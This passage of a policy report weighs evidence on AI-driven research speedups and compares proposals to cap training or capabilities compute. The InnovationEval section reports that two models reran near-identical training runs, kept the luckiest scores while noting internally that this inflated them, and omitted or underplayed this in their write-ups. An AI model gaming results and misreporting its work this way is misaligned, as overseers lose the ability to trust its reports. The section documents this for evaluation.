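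The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for that lowers the uplift to about two. People also now produce tools and charts that they would not have written by hand, and some of these add little to the research. Kwa's central guess for the uplift is 2.5.

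The available estimates of uplift cover different people and months, so they should not agree exactly:

| Source | Period | Uplift | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | spring 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | self-reported value of work |
| Kwa | April to June 2026 | about 2.5 | code merged at Anthropic |
| Anthropic's staff survey | March 2026 | 4 | self-reported output |
| Cotra | autumn 2026 | about 10 | pace of progress at Anthropic |
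| Anthropic staff, informally | autumn 2026 | about 12 | self-reports |

The first row comes from METR (2026). Participants in that survey also reported working three times as fast, but they were probably doing more work of lower value, which is a good reason to discount reports about speed.

Uplift at Anthropic probably rose between the spring and the autumn. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. But coding alone could hardly account for an uplift of ten, which by Kwa's simplest formula would require each person to merge a hundred times as much code as before. For Cotra's figure to be right, AI must also be saving researchers a great deal of time on choosing, designing and interpreting experiments.

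A smaller uplift could still fit METR's result if Tadepalli is right about experiments. With Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes methods improve about 1.7 times as fast. If experiment compute also rises to 2.5 times its previous trend, methods improve 2.5 times as fast, which is within the range Cotra says is needed to double progress. This combination seems more plausible than a tenfold uplift with no additional experiments, though the public evidence can't rule out either.

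### Whole research projects

AI can speed up a researcher more easily than it can replace one, because the researcher can still choose the problem, notice when something has gone wrong and ignore bad suggestions. In two tests in 2026, AI worked without a human researcher.

In July, Kirgis and co-authors gave AI agents two research questions, six days and thousands of dollars. The agents stopped with time and money left over, and reviewers rejected both of the papers they wrote. Two papers are a tiny sample, and reviewers reject many human papers too. The unspent budget is more informative, because the agents could have continued but didn't.

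Epoch AI's InnovationEval compares AI with a specific human discovery. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours, about $6,000 of chip time at $2 an hour, to invent a post-training method better than a strong existing one. The target was the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results themselves.

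| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading |
| Fable 5 | none | no improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | probably in its training data | the highest score, but below SDPO's |
| Fable 5.1 | probably in its training data | below SDPO's score |
| Fable 5, second test | given the paper | below SDPO's score |

GPT-5.6 Sol's higher figure doesn't account for how much its method slowed training. Even the smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

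Both of the original models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, while acknowledging in their internal reasoning that this would inflate the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A laboratory that relied on these models would need people to check all of their work, which would take up the time it was trying to save.

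The models that knew about SDPO did surprisingly badly because they struggled to make the method work. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt it without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

InnovationEval may be a harsher test than it looks, because it compares models with SDPO, an idea that worked well enough to publish, while many ideas that human researchers try fail. It would be fairer to compare the models with a typical research project on the same budget. Epoch AI has also tested only one discovery so far. It reports that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

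Jaffe and Sherburn's better results for Claude Opus 5.5 are compatible with these failures, because their study tested only the design and interpretation of experiments. A model can be excellent at those tasks and still fail at a project that needs every part to go right. This also fits METR's description of Anthropic, where people keep the project on course and AI does much of the work.

### Whether more inference would have helped

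If heavy spending on inference can get around a cap on training compute, a model that fails at research on a small budget might succeed on a very large one. Neither of the two tests used a budget that large. Thousands of dollars is little compared with the $100,000 of usage behind the attack on HAWK, and a laboratory could spend far more on a question it cared about. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, claims that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does, but he gives no figures to support this.

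A larger budget alone would not have helped the agents that left theirs unspent. A laboratory would have to make them keep working, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, which appeared to help somewhat.

When a model searches for lucky results, a bigger budget can make matters worse, because more runs make a useless method look more impressive. Suppose such a method's score varies randomly between runs, following a bell curve. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score, the best of a hundred about 2.5, and the best of a thousand about 3.2.

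The laboratory can solve this problem with fairly little compute by rerunning the winning method a few times and ignoring the original score. The new scores will retain most of a real improvement but little of a lucky one. The models could have done this within their 3,000 GPU-hours, so the failure had more to do with their goal than with a lack of compute.

More attempts might well have helped the models that already knew the method. If each agent has a 5% chance of getting SDPO to work, there is a 99% chance that at least one of a hundred independent agents will succeed. At 3,000 GPU-hours each, they would use about $600,000 of chip time, which Anthropic spends on compute in roughly eight minutes. The laboratory could identify a successful attempt by its score. But the 5% is an assumption, and most of the money would go to experiments rather than thinking.

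Inventing a method of similar value is a harder test of the argument. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 may have needed more thinking to find a good idea, or they may have been unable to recognise one. A useful follow-up would increase the thinking a hundredfold with the same model and GPU-hours. If the share of SDPO's gain they achieved rose from 15% to, say, 60%, heavy inference would look like a substitute for a better researcher, but if it stayed near 15%, the laboratory would probably have to wait for a better model.

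### The acceleration in OpenAI's pre-training loss

OpenAI's record of pre-training loss provides some evidence from a second laboratory. In November 2026, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because under them each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, and so lowers the loss by less than the previous tenfold increase did.

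Since the loss doesn't reflect reasoning, longer thinking at deployment can't have produced this change. OpenAI must have trained better base models, with more compute, better methods, better data or some combination.

AI researchers may not explain the faster fall in OpenAI's loss, because the comparison starts from years when the company relied mostly on post-training and its loss hardly changed. If OpenAI then returned to bigger pre-training runs, the loss would have started to fall much faster even without help from AI. A cap on the size of training runs would prevent that kind of acceleration. The test text was also OpenAI's own code, so adding similar code to the training data could lower the loss by more than it improved the model in general.

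METR's work at Anthropic is better evidence on this question than the loss record, because METR could look at training compute directly and rule out its faster growth as the cause. The loss record does not show which progress would continue under a cap and which would stop.

### Progress with training runs that kept growing

No one has observed a laboratory working under a cap on training compute. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but frontier training runs have still kept getting bigger. That growth presumably contributes as much to the pace of progress now as it did before the acceleration.

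Cotra's first step gives a rough estimate of how much progress a cap would remove. If better methods and larger training runs again each provided half of the old pace, a cap at a fixed size would remove the half that came from larger runs. The table compares the remaining pace with the old one for several of METR's estimates. The last column assumes that half of the improvement in methods depends on growing runs, as some research on algorithmic progress suggests it might.

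| Acceleration without a cap | Pace under a fixed size cap | Pace if half of the gains in methods need growing runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.4 times | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1.9 times | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 2.9 times | 2.4 | 1.2 |

At METR's main estimate, a capped Anthropic could improve its models 1.4 times as fast as it did before the acceleration, when it had no cap. That would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the cap to slow progress. But if half of the gains in methods need growing training runs, the pace would be only 0.7 times the old one, and METR's lower estimates would put it lower still.

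The acceleration shown in the table also depended on the models available at the time. Code output per person at Anthropic more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when Kwa believes staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. If that model needed a larger training run than a cap would have allowed, Anthropic would have had to get the same uplift from an older model with more inference, or wait for better methods to make up the difference. A cap that began today would not have that effect, because Anthropic would still have its existing models.

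## Which kinds of cap would cover a laboratory's own inference

Most proposed caps apply to the models a laboratory trains, so it could still run its existing models as much as it likes. Two kinds of proposal would also restrict inference. One limits the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, including the compute for running AI researchers. The other limits which models may do AI research.

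| Proposal | What it limits | Effect on running AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Size or growth cap | operations in each training run | none |
| MIRI team's thresholds | operations in training and post-training | none |
| Perplexity limit | how well a pre-trained model predicts text | none |
| Compute reallocation | share of compute spent on capabilities | they share one allowance with experiments and training |
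| Waiting period | which models may do AI research | any amount, but only with older models |

### Caps on the size of training runs

Size caps and growth caps both let a laboratory run as many automated AI researchers as it can afford and use their discoveries in its next full-sized training run.

A fixed cap on the size of training runs would slow progress only a little more than a cap on their growth, because under either cap most progress would come from research, which neither limits. Cotra estimates that larger runs and better methods each used to add 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to Anthropic's effective compute. At those rates, a size cap would leave half of the progress, and a growth cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would leave 64%. If better methods now add two orders of magnitude a year, which is roughly what METR's main estimate implies, Anthropic would improve its models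 1.4 times as fast as it used to under the size cap and 1.6 times as fast under the growth cap.

Some rules would postpone training runs instead of limiting their size. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that this creates a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that the laboratory has found but not yet used in training. A rival could steal these methods before the regulator approves a run, and once it does, the laboratory can use them all at once. Heavy spending on automated research would build up the stock faster. A size cap creates less of an overhang, because the laboratory can use most discoveries straight away in a run of the permitted size, and only those that need a larger run go unused.

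### The MIRI team's thresholds

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants countries to agree to stop work on superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely. Ruiloba Portilla lists the three compute thresholds in the proposed agreement:

- **10²² FLOP:** larger training runs need declaration, approval and oversight.
- **10²³ FLOP:** the agreement prohibits post-training runs above this size.
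- **10²⁴ FLOP:** it prohibits any training run above this size.

The highest threshold is a five-hundredth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used as an example earlier, so no laboratory could train a new model the way it trains frontier models today. However, the thresholds alone don't limit how much a laboratory runs the models it already has.

The separate threshold for post-training matters because laboratories use post-training to teach a model to do with little inference what previously took a lot. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in the standard proportions has about 10¹¹ parameters. Generating the attempts in the round of distillation described earlier would take a model of that size 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the threshold. If the agreement counts those attempts as post-training, the laboratory can't complete one such round, but if it counts only the updates to the model's parameters, the laboratory could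 complete over a thousand.

Ruiloba Portilla thinks thresholds like these remain useful but should allow for what inference can add. If a regulator wanted the effect of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit and expected extra inference to be worth a tenfold increase in training compute, it would have to set the limit at 10²³. It would also need to revise this allowance, because on most of the benchmarks in Ruiloba Portilla's data, newer models kept improving up to higher token counts than older ones did.

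### A limit on perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a pre-trained model predicts the next token in text it wasn't trained on. Its logarithm is the pre-training loss discussed earlier. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and as a basis for shared safety standards.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, equivalent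 to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The exact level would matter a great deal. According to Cotra and Denain, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would take OpenAI eleven months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one.

Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit covers improvements in training efficiency. If AI researchers find a way to train a better base model with the same compute, a laboratory under a compute cap keeps the whole gain, while one under a perplexity limit reaches the ceiling sooner. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity a much better basis for a cap than compute alone because greater efficiency seems to account for much of the recent acceleration.

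But the limit on pre-training perplexity would leave post-training and inference unrestricted. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply that post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. They think this system could then most likely build smarter AI despite the limit. They admit that nobody knows how far post-training can go without better pre-training.

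Ivanov concludes from the study of open-weight models described earlier that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the study's result applies to the leading laboratories, which it may not. A laboratory under the limit would move people and chips into post-training and longer thinking, which could speed up the gains from those methods or exhaust them sooner.

Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them seem closer to a shared limit. OpenAI employees replied that the measure is easy to adjust and that the company wasn't making a specific proposal yet.

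### A limit on all capabilities compute

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit that would cover a laboratory's own inference. AI companies would first disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The companies would then move compute from "capabilities R&D" to customers and safety research. Capabilities R&D includes training more capable models, experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and any internal inference that supports this work.

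Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with two example disclosures:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the limit, so capabilities work falls from 66% to 20% of the company's compute. Larsen and Dean use a stricter cap of 15% for their main estimate.

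Under this cap, a company with a $40 billion compute budget would have $6 billion for all its capabilities work, compared with about $26 billion at 66%. If it spent $4 billion on running AI researchers, as in the earlier example, it would have only $2 billion left for experiments and training. The AI researchers and their experiments would have to share the same capped budget, whereas a training cap frees chips for running AI researchers.

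The limit also has more effect as AI takes over the research. Going from 66% to 15% cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. Under Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour slightly more weight than compute, progress falls to about half its previous pace if people do all the thinking, because only the experiments shrink, and to less than a quarter if AI does it, because the cut applies to labour as well. Tadepalli's argument that experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration also supports limiting R&D compute.

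Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The delay must depend on how fast companies add chips, because the cap is a share of a growing total. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, 15% of it will match the 66% originally used for capabilities after about 13 months. Its capabilities compute would then follow the path it would have taken without the cap, 13 months late. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the lag is 19 months. The delay would be shorter if the company used less than two-thirds of its compute for capabilities before the cap, or if much of that work fell outside the cap's definition.

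Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a longer-lasting regime. A company could also move its chips back to capabilities work once the cap ended, which would sharply speed up progress.

### Telling safety work from capabilities work

Larsen and Dean count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also makes models safer. On the proposal's website, they concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases (Dean and Larsen, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). For instance, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and a better research assistant. Faster inference code helps customers, but it also lets the laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips.

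Internal inference is particularly hard to classify, because the same agent might work on a safety monitor and on training code on the same day. Under the proposal, a company would log the model, the number of tokens, the chip-hours and any AI research jobs that the agent launched. AI and human classifiers would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Companies would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects picked at random from the work they had classified as not improving capabilities.

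Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow progress, the restriction should still work if companies relabel or adjust their activities, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. They point out that the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, passes all three. But restricting everything would leave no compute for safety research, and it would keep the models from outside users, whose access spreads power and information about what AI can do.

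They therefore prefer to count too much rather than too little. A company that has to count some harmless safety work loses a little of its allowance, whereas exempting work that improves capabilities could undo the slowdown. They also ignore activities that take little compute. This approach disadvantages research that helps with both safety and capabilities, since it would have to compete with everything else under the 15% cap.

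The AI Futures Project had suggested another solution in August. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It would publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions, so it would gain little advantage over its rivals if that work also improved capabilities. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to judge whether it did. Rivals could still use whatever the company published, however.

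### Customers and confidentiality

Limiting all inference would be the most direct way to cover AI research, but it would also restrict everyone who uses AI for ordinary work. The reallocation proposal avoids this by leaving customers' compute out of the cap. In the example disclosures, customers' share of compute rises from about a fifth to half. Customers would get more or cheaper answers, but the models would improve more slowly.

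In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) considers the opposite choice, moving compute from customers to safety research. In Gan's model, this does not change when new capabilities arrive. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving the compute early reduces it to 51%, and a starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research.

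If that is right, slowing capabilities research adds little to the benefit of funding safety properly. But the model assumes a rate at which safety research turns compute into lower risk, and nobody has measured that rate. A policy that doesn't delay automated research would also do little to reassure someone who worries mainly about it getting out of control.

Disclosure has its own problems. Companies promise some customers that they won't keep what those customers send, so the logs would contain no transcripts of that use. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Regular reports on how a company divides its compute could also reveal commercial secrets. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position. On verification, Dean and Larsen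 think their basic auditing method would be too weak under strong pressure to cheat, though they argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

### Delays before internal use

A better model speeds up research only once the laboratory uses it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

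Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for capabilities research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before the critical point, so the waits would total 84 days.

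Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is less dismissive. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

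By contrast, the same model predicts that Anthropic's decision to postpone a pre-training run by six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The predicted delay is short because research continues during the six weeks, so the later run can use better methods.

During a waiting period, a laboratory can still use its older models and make them think for longer. Nine months of progress at the frontier has recently been equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training compute. At the exchange rates given earlier, a laboratory could make up for a nine-month wait by using roughly seven to ten times as many tokens. For a 14-day wait, it would need about 12% more tokens. These figures assume that the older model hasn't reached a plateau and that the exchange rates hold for research, which nobody has shown.

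Heavy inference could therefore weaken even the longest of these delays. Under that rule, from the AI Futures Project's August proposals, companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Heavy inference would matter even more under a freeze, which bars a company from using any model above a chosen capability level for AI research. The laboratory would then depend on running the permitted models more heavily or more efficiently.

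A limit on capabilities compute would restrict that extra thinking. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps about as good as deployment delays or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a delay has more effect in the long term.

### The case for an incomplete cap

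A training cap can slow progress even though it does not limit inference, because extra inference only partly makes up for less training compute. A laboratory under such a cap could still improve its research by spending more on inference, but it would lack the larger models that would have made better use of the same spending.

Training caps are also easier to administer, because a regulator has to watch a small number of very large runs rather than the vast number of requests a company's models answer. *Beyond Training* accepts training thresholds as a useful first screen for powerful models but considers them insufficient without rules for inference.

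Larsen and colleagues defend a perplexity limit on similar grounds, arguing that it would still slow development and that once companies had agreed on one limit, they could add others for post-training. They think an incomplete limit would do harm mainly if it took the place of a better one, or if a later speedup outweighed the time gained. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman gives more weight to the second danger. He considers limits on models a fundamentally bad way to slow AI down, because companies keep accumulating better algorithms in the meantime.

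Suppose a cap halves the pace of progress for two years and then ends, leaving the laboratory a year behind where it would have been. If unused methods and spare chips let it catch up in three months, it makes fifteen months of ordinary progress in that time, five times the usual pace. Safety researchers would have had up to a year longer to prepare for each new level of capability, but during the catch-up they would have far less time than usual. Larsen and colleagues point out that governments could avoid this burst by keeping the cap in place or lifting it gradually.
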